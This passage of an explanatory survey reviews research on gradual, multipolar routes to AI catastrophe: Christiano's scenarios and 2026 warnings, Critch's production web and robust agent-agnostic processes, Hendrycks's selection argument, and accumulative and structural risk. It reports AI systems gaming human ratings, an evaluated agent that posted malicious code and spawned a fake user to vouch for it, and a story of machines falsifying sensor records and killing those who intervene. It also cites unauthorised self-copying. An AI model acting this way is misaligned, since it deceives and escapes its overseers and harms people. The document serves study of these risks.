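Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that the catastrophe had taken each of several forms. The choices were a single superintelligent system that takes over quickly, Part I, Part II, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else. For each of the five named scenarios, the median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent and the mean between 15 and 18 per cent. The summary gave only these ranges, not a separate figure for Part I. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20 per cent.

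These estimates assume that an AI catastrophe occurs, so they do not give the overall chance of Part I. Scott Alexander reported in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that the same respondents gave a median probability of about 10 per cent to an AI catastrophe of any kind. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 1 per cent for Part I, but this is only a crude guide, because the result may differ from the median of each respondent's own combined estimate.

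Respondents disagreed widely. Each scenario got a probability of 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less. Median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The wording probably also lowered the figure for Part I, because respondents were to count it only if neither Part II nor the single-system takeover occurred. Anyone who agreed with Christiano that power-seeking makes Part I permanent might have assigned much of its probability to other scenarios.

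The survey is better evidence of how opinion had shifted. Since entering the field, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-system takeover. On average, respondents now considered Christiano's two scenarios about as likely as the takeover, though researchers had studied both far less.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano became much more worried. In 2019 he had told Shulman that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. On 9 November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be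 as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

The outcome he warned about is closest to Part II. In his second lecture, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that AI systems could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut them down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame AI, the government or the technology companies. This resembles the generals whose orders aren't followed, but here the public also can't tell what is happening.

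Part I is more relevant to the cause. Christiano had helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. In *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Field's report on the lectures, Christiano and the host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called this method a temporary fix because it rewards a system for high ratings rather than for helping people. Systems are learning to game those ratings. Christiano's example was an agent, based on Anthropic's model Claude, that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. The agent was still trying to complete its assigned task, so the case shows a system deceiving people to reach a measurable goal, and is weaker evidence that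 systems want influence for its own sake.

The biggest change from 2019 is in how fast Christiano thinks AI could improve. He wrote in 2019 that if AI improved fast enough, he would expect something closer to the sudden takeover he was arguing against, with the same problems playing out inside one laboratory. In the interview with Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. That would leave little time for police forces, companies and parliaments to drift as they do in Part I. He wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models from theft, because if China stole a superintelligence, the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw things going wrong.

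## Critch's 2021 account of processes that no single actor controls

In Christiano's scenario, competition keeps people using AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave competition a larger role. He thought it could lead to human extinction even if each system served its own user fairly well, so aligning one system with one person would not be enough. He set out his reasons with David Krueger in 2020, and in March 2021 he published several stories about how this might happen. Christiano thought the stories were about misaligned AI, and argued with Critch at length in the comments.

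### From one person and one system to many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand machines tasks they want done. In single/single delegation, one person relies on one AI system, and an institution counts as one person if it is united enough to act like one. In multi/multi delegation, many people with different aims rely on many systems. Most of the technical research cited as relevant to catastrophic risk dealt with single/single delegation.

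Critch and Krueger expected that no one would keep sole control of a powerful system for long, and they called this the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories would try to reproduce its capabilities.

The multi/multi case may not need its own technical research, because people might manage it through ordinary diplomacy. Critch and Krueger gave evidence on both sides. In favor of diplomacy, governments signed the Montreal Protocol only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. Against it, competing investors' trading algorithms interacted to produce the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which precedent AI would follow, but they thought it wise to work out technical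 solutions before the world became unstable enough to need them. This is a reason for precaution, but it does not show that such failures are likely.

Critch and Krueger's report also describes how unemployment could lead to extinction. AI systems gradually replace workers until machines do most of the trading and consuming. They considered this bleak, but not yet a threat to survival. It becomes one if autonomous companies also take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, because the automated economy can then supply its own raw materials and grow without people. People would have nothing left to offer in trade, and so no leverage over what the companies do.

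Critch and Krueger called such an economy "prepotent", meaning that it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and that people could not stop it even if they all agreed to try. They called the last step the human fragility argument. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, whereas machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars. An economy that grows without regard for human needs will therefore probably destroy one of these conditions eventually, through its resource use or waste.

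The argument's weakest step is from losing jobs to losing leverage. People without jobs can still vote, own shares and call the police, and Critch and Krueger said little about how such people would lose those powers. Critch's later stories partly explain this.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post from November 2020, Critch said that about half his motivation for writing was a concern that progress on single/single alignment (aligning one AI system with one person) would not keep humanity safe. Part of his reasoning was that if people and machines carry out an AI-related operation a million times, each with a small, independent chance of catastrophe, then each operation must be 99.99994 per cent safe to give even a 55 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A method that works almost every time for one user may therefore be far from good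 enough for a whole society.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch named the danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A RAAP is a process among many actors that tends to stay on course no matter which of them carry out its steps. His example was a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times and the group still arrives.

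A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. A tour group is robust if it can lose a tourist for a few minutes and carry on, but it isn't agent-agnostic if it depends on its guide to find the way. A line of people passing buckets of water to a fire is agent-agnostic because they can swap places freely, but it isn't robust, because the water stops as soon as somebody walks off.

Critch suspected that, on some routes to extinction, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend away from a restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. He therefore treated robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs) as a problem of mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested people to a good result.

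Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained it in terms of roles. To understand a failure of this kind, he would ask whether the market had monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what any particular firm had done. He thought the most likely failures would come from the way markets work and might justify new antitrust action against AI companies.

### The production web

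Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers. It analyzes a company's cash flow and communications, recommends more profitable decisions, and soon directs the staff itself. Companies without it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and utilities, begin to trade with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch called this network the production web. One of its companies then develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of the network's human workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

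At first people benefit from this. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which protects the companies in court, because antitrust policy focuses mainly on harm to consumers. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors no longer have a paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

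Critch then retold the story with the steps in a different order. In the second version, companies automate their engineers first and their managers later. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries copy them or lose importance. Officials who want to shut the network down realise they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

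All three versions end in extinction. The production web requires someone to automate management and someone to automate engineering, but the outcome doesn't depend on who does either or which comes first. It also requires human banks and regulators to fall behind eventually, but it doesn't matter when. If Critch was right about this, a law protecting managers' jobs or a programme to modernise the banks would mostly change the order of events.

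A fourth version takes less than two years to reach the same point. Its companies are "decentralized autonomous organizations", programs that make deals and hold money without human managers. Within six months they are arranging the construction of mines and factories. They soon give away large numbers of houses, and they give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation. By the second year, factories are building more factories across the surface of the Earth.

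These variations explain agent-agnosticism clearly, but they are weak evidence for it, since an author can make any number of stories end the same way. One reader valued the post enough to require everyone they mentored to study it, but found its economics unconvincing. In Critch's stories, a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. But real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers may refuse to deal with machines.

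### Control loops

Critch thought that a robust process probably has a control loop, a feedback mechanism that corrects departures from its course. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to faster rivals until it automates or shrinks, and either way more of the economy becomes automated. Critch credited Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective as an earlier version of this thinking, though he thought they had paid too little attention to control loops.

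Suppose, to illustrate the loop, that an economy has ten companies of equal size. One is automated and grows by 8 per cent a year, while the other nine grow by 3 per cent. After *t* years, the automated company's share of output is 1.08ᵗ / (1.08ᵗ + 9 × 1.03ᵗ). The share starts at 10 per cent, passes half after a little under 50 years and reaches about 93 per cent after 100. Since the ten companies start out the same, the result doesn't depend on which of them automated first.

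Suppose a government closes the automated company after 20 years, and one of the remaining nine immediately automates and starts growing at 8 per cent. The new leader begins with a ninth of output and passes half of the total about 44 years later, so the closure delays that point by less than two decades. A rule that held every automated company to 4 per cent growth would delay it far longer, until about year 227, because it would act on the competition among all the companies rather than on one of them.

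Critch thought it was necessary both to try to give every AI system a strong preference against harming or sidelining people, and to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He compared the two views behind these efforts to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other. He also didn't think every RAAP was bad. He endorsed Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI, since it might produce safeguards as persistently as other markets produce goods.

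### The flash war

In Critch's other main example, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically with all its weapons. A system malfunctions, reports an attack that isn't happening, and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other version, people watch the system's reports, but their governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate if it detects an attack, so the same malfunction leads to the same war.

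Keeping a person in the loop, a common safeguard, fails here because the person has orders to do what the machine would have done. Both versions involve the same process, deterrence. Critch acknowledged that one could call this war an accident, and that a more reliable detector would make it less likely. But the malfunction kills everyone only because two distrustful countries have promised to destroy each other and have no way to de-escalate.

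### Would aligned companies still serve their owners?

Christiano asked where in the production web an aligned company does something its shareholders would not want. He argued that such a company would automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they did, then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but it does not determine who benefits in the end. If water and oxygen were running out, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as to build factories, and an aligned chief executive would warn the board. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story were misaligned, and that solving intent alignment would be enough to prevent the outcome.

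Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets regularly with its board, whose members correct it when it strays from what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without holding them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every company's board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to negotiate an agreement. Critch regarded this as the boards' failure to bargain, since the machine was following instructions.

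Christiano considers a machine that keeps its owners content while moving away from what they want a central example of misalignment. Another reader suggested that Critch and Christiano were making different assumptions about how much effort the meetings to check the system would take. If a few people could check it in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned, and the pressure to save those days would cause most of the harm. But if a proper check took much of the effort that went into training the system, the main problem would be that nobody knew how to align it without so much extra work. This is probably the most useful way to state their disagreement, because researchers could estimate how much effort such checks require.

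They also differed over how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano thought it lost very little. He estimated that if an investor saved 95 per cent of their income in a world where the average was 99 per cent, their share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is slightly less than a third, which makes his case stronger.

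Critch agreed that supporting humanity would take few resources in the long run, but he worried that ruthless competitors could get ahead in the early years, before anyone had agreed on limits. In his example, a subculture in one country comes to value efficiency above everything else, so gradually that the country's leaders don't intervene. The country pulls ahead, and its rival lets a similar subculture grow in order to keep up. Because the two subcultures want the same simple thing, Critch thought they might cooperate better with each other than the two countries could, and eventually displace both countries.

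Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. He argued that if American and Chinese companies both make widgets, an American company that gives its methods to the Chinese ones will lose money and fall behind. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that serve their owners could make the same bargain, so Critch's example doesn't explain why companies that care only about production would win.

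Carl Shulman, who had questioned the ending of Christiano's 2019 scenario, agreed with Christiano this time. He argued that a few governments control much of the world economy and have legal power over an even larger part of the AI industry. They already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war. Shulman thought that if honest AI advisers told these governments' leaders that competition was about to kill them and everyone else, the leaders would want to stop it and would be few enough to reach a deal. He added that this might change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers.

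Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3 per cent. These personal estimates explain why he wanted more researchers to work on cooperation. Technology companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what they wanted, and he thought far fewer people were working on how those companies could agree to restrain themselves.

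### Christiano's counter-story

In April 2021, Christiano published a story of his own, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post, which he found similar in many ways, reminded him to publish it. "Outer" alignment concerns the goal that training rewards. In this story, the machines correctly learn the goal of making things look good to people, but that is the wrong goal.

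AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons. As in Part I of Christiano's 2019 scenario, people judge the systems by measurable results, and repairs work at first. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, so developers add a large penalty for fraud discovered later. A factory colludes with its auditors, so people audit the auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but make the city's communications report that all is well, so the army also checks satellites. Each repair makes the systems avoid anything that people might later discover and object to.

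Eventually AI systems build and maintain the sensors, and people can't tell a real warning from a false one. Investigators can take a factory apart without learning what its machines are for. In the end, machines seize the cameras and data centres, replace the records with ones that permanently show good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

In Christiano's story, competition again keeps any one country from shutting the systems down alone. The story differs from Critch's in what the machines are trying to do. Christiano said that every machine in his story was misaligned, because each looked for plans that people would approve of in hindsight, without aiming to give people what they actually wanted. He did not consider the story typical of what he expected. He had deliberately made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he thought they would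 be.

Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for a newsletter, found them plausible and very similar. He thought each story depended on failures of both coordination and intent alignment, and that greatly reducing either failure would make the story implausible. His best guess was that additional technical researchers would do more good by working on intent alignment, but he thought it mattered more which subject a researcher found more interesting. Critch enthusiastically agreed with this last point.

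### What the growth example settles

The calculation with ten companies supports part of Critch's argument. If automated companies have a lasting advantage, they will come to dominate output whichever company automates first, and closing one of them will not change that for long. But the calculation assumes this advantage. One commenter asked Critch for a study of a single RAAP that would explain its causes, the evidence that it exists and its effects on particular dangers. For the pressure to automate, such a study might measure how much faster automated companies grow, how long their lead lasts and whether companies that refuse to automate shrink.

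Companies can also grow wealthier while their share of output shrinks. Over the 100 years in the example, the nine other companies become about 19 times as large, even though their share of output falls from 90 to 7 per cent. Automated companies could still harm them by outbidding them for land or poisoning their water, but the claim that this would happen needs a separate argument.

The example also does not distinguish automated companies that serve people from those that only expand, and Critch and Christiano disagreed about how large the gap in growth between them would be. Suppose one of each starts at the same size, and the company that only expands grows by 8 per cent a year. If serving people reduces the other's growth to 7.9 per cent, it will still have 48 per cent of their combined output after 100 years. If its growth falls to 6 per cent, it will have 13 per cent. Christiano expected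 a small gap if alignment was solved, while Critch expected a damaging one unless companies and countries agreed on limits. Better alignment methods could reduce the cost of serving people, and an agreement could make every company bear that cost, so the arithmetic is consistent with Shah's view that either would help.

### Two groups of researchers who rarely met

Critch also complained that almost no one thought in technical terms about both existential risk from AI and agent-agnostic processes. Many researchers studied such processes in technical terms. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, for example, they train several AI systems together by trial and error and watch how the systems form alliances or exhaust a shared resource. But among people concerned about existential risk, those who had studied agent-agnostic processes were mostly social scientists and humanities scholars.

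Critch's best counterexample was *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Dafoe wrote with DeepMind researchers experienced in multi-agent learning. A commenter thought the complaint was a little unfair because Critch's own list of earlier work included plenty by people in the AI safety community. Critch replied that he should have asked for more communication between the groups.

Critch did not want safety researchers simply to join the other field. In his November 2020 post, he had given multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for how much it would help humanity survive. He expected companies to use it mostly to run fleets of fast-moving machines, and feared that even research on cooperation could help machines work together in ways that excluded people. But he gave it 6 out of 10 for what a safety researcher could learn from it. He gave his highest scores for helpfulness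 to accountability and to interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. Shulman also doubted that technical work on multi-agent learning would help much, because aligned AI systems could do it themselves once they were clever enough.

Critch predicted in 2021 that researchers concerned with existential risk would neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years. In 2023, he and Stuart Russell classified society-wide risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cited both ARCHES and the RAAPs post in April 2025. These citations are only modest evidence that Critch influenced technical safety researchers, the people he had most wanted to interest in the problem.

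## Four attempts to classify the risk, 2023 to 2024

In June 2023, Critch and Stuart Russell published *TASRA*, a paper classifying the ways AI could harm a whole society. It included the production web, which had previously been described in a forum post. A few weeks earlier, leading AI scientists and executives had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Russell (2023) pointed out that most research papers on dangers of this scale still dealt with a single misaligned system. Dan Hendrycks, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Kyle Kilian also wrote papers in 2023 and 2024 that covered other sources of risk. Alexander, Christiano and Critch had already described much of what was in these papers, but the papers added definitions that other researchers could cite and dispute.

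### Harm that nobody is accountable for

Critch and Russell sorted harms with a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. Safety engineers use similar trees to check that they have thought of every way a machine can fail. Since each question has only two answers, every harm ends up in one of six types:

1. Diffusion of responsibility: no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology.
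2. "Bigger than expected": one group is accountable, but it did not expect a major effect on society.
3. "Worse than expected": the creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk.
4. Wilful indifference: they anticipated harm and accepted it as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit.
5. Criminal weaponization: creators outside government intend the harm.
6. State weaponization: creators acting for a government intend it.

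The production web is a story of the first type, for which Critch and Russell cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Critch and Russell also told a smaller story of this type. Employers screen applicants with a free program that predicts whether someone will be arrested in the next year. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same program, which treats unemployment as a sign of crime, so they suspect and arrest more unemployed people. The program learns from news of the arrests and predicts an even higher risk for the people arrested. Regulators struggle to ban it because it uses only information that anyone can get or buy.

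Unlike Critch's 2021 stories, the new version of the production web includes a way out. In the best case, people shut the companies down and then endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Critch and Russell compared people's dependence on the companies to that of certain ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees.

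Critch and Russell thought that auditing companies one at a time would not be enough, because no company in the story would notice the whole pattern. They wanted governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and at least one institution to watch the worldwide "algorithmic economy" and assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. As a possible starting point, companies could report how much computing power they use, as they already report their use of money.

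Critch and Russell acknowledged that a classification can cover every harm without being useful, since one could also sort harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their accountability question is hard to answer for the production web because the answer depends on what counts as "the technology". Nobody created the network as a whole. If each company's management software is considered separately, it has identifiable makers, and the same harm might count as "worse than expected", or as wilful indifference if the makers suspect harm and carry on. The choice matters because a court could hold one maker liable but not a network.

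The first type is also very broad. Critch and Russell described it as a hedge in case the other five did not cover everything, and it includes harms as different as an unfair hiring tool and the possible end of humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that the classification also does not account for how many people help to cause a catastrophe. Still, *TASRA* gave diffuse responsibility a place in the research literature. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, included *TASRA* among the classifications it reviewed.

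### Does competition select for selfish AI?

Critch's stories concern what competition does to companies. In March 2023, Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, had already considered what it does to the AI systems that companies use. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) examines which traits help an AI system spread. It divides behaviour into selfish and altruistic. A system behaves selfishly if it increases its own spread, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. A parasite is selfish in the same sense when it drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a cow will eat it.

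The argument is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Hendrycks based the first premise on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction. AI development meets all three because companies use many different systems, they base new models on old ones or imitate their rivals, and customers adopt some products more than others.

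Hendrycks illustrated the second premise with the rules that companies might give their AI agents. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent will usually behave like the first, but it can also break the law when doing so is profitable and unlikely to be detected. It therefore does slightly better, and other companies copy it, which is the same process by which Alexander's rats lost their art.

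The Price equation, which Hendrycks cited, describes this kind of change mathematically. If copying is exact, the average level of a trait changes in each round by Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*, where *z* is an individual's level of the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. In an invented example, 10 per cent of agents follow the laxer rule and leave 1.2 copies each, while the strict agents leave 1.1. The average is then 1.11 and the covariance is 0.009, so the lax agents' share rises from 10 to 10.8 per cent in one round. If these copying rates hold, lax agents will become the majority in the 26th round.

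Hendrycks thought competition had already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep learning replaced such programs because it performed better, although people understand much less about how it reaches its answers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) soon repeated the selection argument in a broader survey. The paper even counted an AI system's behavior as selfish when the system helps people develop a more intelligent but less interpretable successor.

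Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet that they are little help in predicting which traits will spread. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser. Browsers vary, new versions resemble old ones, and Chrome displaced Internet Explorer, largely because Chrome worked better for its users.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich used dogs to make this objection. Breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and when dogs attack people, breeders often kill them or stop them from breeding. This selection meets all of Lewontin's conditions but produces nearly the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich replied that the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.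 They considered present AI systems domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. They added that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems to kill, much as people have bred fighting dogs.

The invented example supports this objection. If inspectors delete a fifth of the lax agents in every round, lax agents will leave an average of 0.96 copies each. The covariance turns negative, and their share falls from 10 to 8.8 per cent after one round. Deleting about one in twelve per round would be enough to stop their share from growing.

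Boudry and Friederich also doubted that market competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the lawsuits that followed the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to some early predictions. But airline passengers can die in a crash, so they have a good reason to choose a safer airline. As Dafoe had pointed out in 2020, competitors neglect the kinds of safety that don't help them win, and much of the danger from AI falls on people who are not customers.

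Selectors may also fail to recognise the trait they want to remove. Hendrycks had noted that an AI system can spread by appearing useful without being so. Boudry and Friederich answered that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from breeders, which makes the argument circular. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it does not rule out Christiano's example of a system that behaves well in training because it wants paperclips later.

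In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels separated "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction, but Müller and his colleagues found the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. They also noted that when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, many people choose which versions spread.

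Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that dogs and crops have always had many independent breeders, yet their breeding is still not blind selection. He pointed out that programmers have made chess programs far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas companies give AI agents access to email, money and other software. Boudry accepted that some AI systems would plausibly "go feral" one day and reproduce without supervision. He expected a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

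Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, agreed with Hendrycks that breeding itself is dangerous. People can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but it removes one obstacle to uncontrolled selection.

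Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest as the claim that competition will favour selfish systems if selfishness gives them an advantage and people can't detect it or won't act on it. How often this happens depends on testing, liability and the rules that companies face, so it can't be inferred from Lewontin's three conditions.

### Small harms and a sudden collapse

The classifications by Hendrycks and by Critch and Russell concern where dangerous AI comes from. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies the paths by which it could lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh also wanted to connect two groups of researchers who had grown apart, those studying existential risk and those studying AI ethics. In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton had said that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and that he did not consider hers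 "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argued that harms studied in AI ethics, such as manipulation, surveillance and job loss, could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe.

Her "decisive hypothesis" is the usual view, in which a superintelligent system typically causes an abrupt catastrophe. Under her "accumulative hypothesis", smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. That event may be no larger than the disruptions before it.

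Kasirzadeh borrowed the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. An initial disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads to the systems that depend on it. Those systems build on the mistaken output and make the error larger, or the effects return to their source and the cycle repeats. Past a critical threshold, a small further disturbance changes how the whole system behaves. She applied this to the economy, politics and the military, which are so closely linked that damage to one can spread to the others. Perrow had described tightly coupled technology in similar terms, but Kasirzadeh extended the idea from single plants to society.

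Her main example is a scenario set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. In the political part of her analysis, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

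These harms can make each other worse. For example, a long power cut is easier to survive if people believe official instructions about where to find water. If they have seen hundreds of convincing fakes, they may ignore the real instructions, and an attack that would once have caused only inconvenience could cause deaths and riots.

Damage accumulates only if it outpaces repair. Suppose a society can withstand a shock of size 100, and AI-related harms reduce this capacity by 6 each year while repairs restore 4. After 30 years it can withstand only 40, so a shock of 50 that it could have survived at the start will now break it. Kasirzadeh allowed for temporary recoveries but assumed that fragility would increase overall. She also left setting critical thresholds to later work, which makes it difficult to tell whether a society is approaching one.

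It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. By Bostrom's standard, a breakdown of trade and government would be endurable if humanity could eventually recover. In Part II of Christiano's scenario, hostile AI systems prevent recovery, but in Kasirzadeh's account the damaged institutions would have to be beyond repair for some other reason.

Accumulative risk is easy to confuse with a gradual and permanent loss of human influence, since both develop slowly. Under the accumulative hypothesis, institutions grow fragile and then fail. In the production web, the companies become more productive and secure, and people lose influence because the economy works well without them. This loss needs no trigger, and there may be no moment of collapse. Backup power stations and better defences against cyberattacks would reduce the risk Kasirzadeh describes, but they would do little for people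 whose work and consent no longer matter, and might make the automated companies harder to stop.

Yet mass unemployment could contribute to both outcomes. It makes a society more fragile by leaving people poor and angry, and it takes away their power to strike. Which effect matters more would depend on how governments responded. Generous payments to the unemployed, for example, might prevent riots without restoring their influence.

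### Structural risk as a category of its own

In June 2024, Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* divided structural risk itself into three categories, based on where social structure enters the chain of causes behind a harm. Antecedent structural causes are existing conditions that shape how people build and use AI, such as a race between companies. Antecedent system causes begin with AI, which changes the conditions in which people act. In deleterious feedback loops, the changes reinforce each other. The first two categories correspond closely to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions from 2019, so Kilian's main addition was the feedback loops.

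Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, described a loop of this kind. Officials and managers turn to AI for advice on problems too complicated to work out alone, so they can't easily tell when the advice is bad. They come to trust the AI more than they should, relax their checks and use it for more decisions, which encourages other organisations to do the same. A mistake that would have harmed one organisation can then affect many at once. Pilditch concluded that the harm grows faster than the number of users, because each new user also makes others more likely to trust the tool.

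Kilian proposed that researchers map such links, simulate them on computers and have policymakers and national security officials play through them in games. In a simulation of Pilditch's loop, a researcher could add a rule that every organisation must review its decisions a year later, and see whether trust still grows faster than accuracy. Games could show how officials respond when a rival breaks an agreement, which a fixed model leaves out.

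A simulation's results depend on how strong its designers assume each link to be. Pilditch's loop may die out if they assume that each bad decision makes people trust AI slightly less, but it will grow if they assume that bad decisions go unnoticed. Researchers would need measurements to choose between these assumptions. The categories also overlap, because any loop contains both structural conditions that affect AI and effects of AI on those conditions. An analyst may classify the same arms race as a cause, an effect or a loop, depending on where they start. Clarke and Whittlestone had avoided this problem in 2022 by treating structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk.

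Kilian's paper helped keep the 2019 terms in use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cited both it and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's original article.

### An early use of the name

On 1 February 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, a short article for general readers. It appeared almost a year before the paper "Gradual Disempowerment". Eisenpress (2024) argued that an AI takeover might have "no single dramatic moment". Companies that refused to appoint AI managers would lose to those that did. Political parties would use AI first to target voters, then to write policy and influence the choice of candidates, and parties that held back would lose elections.

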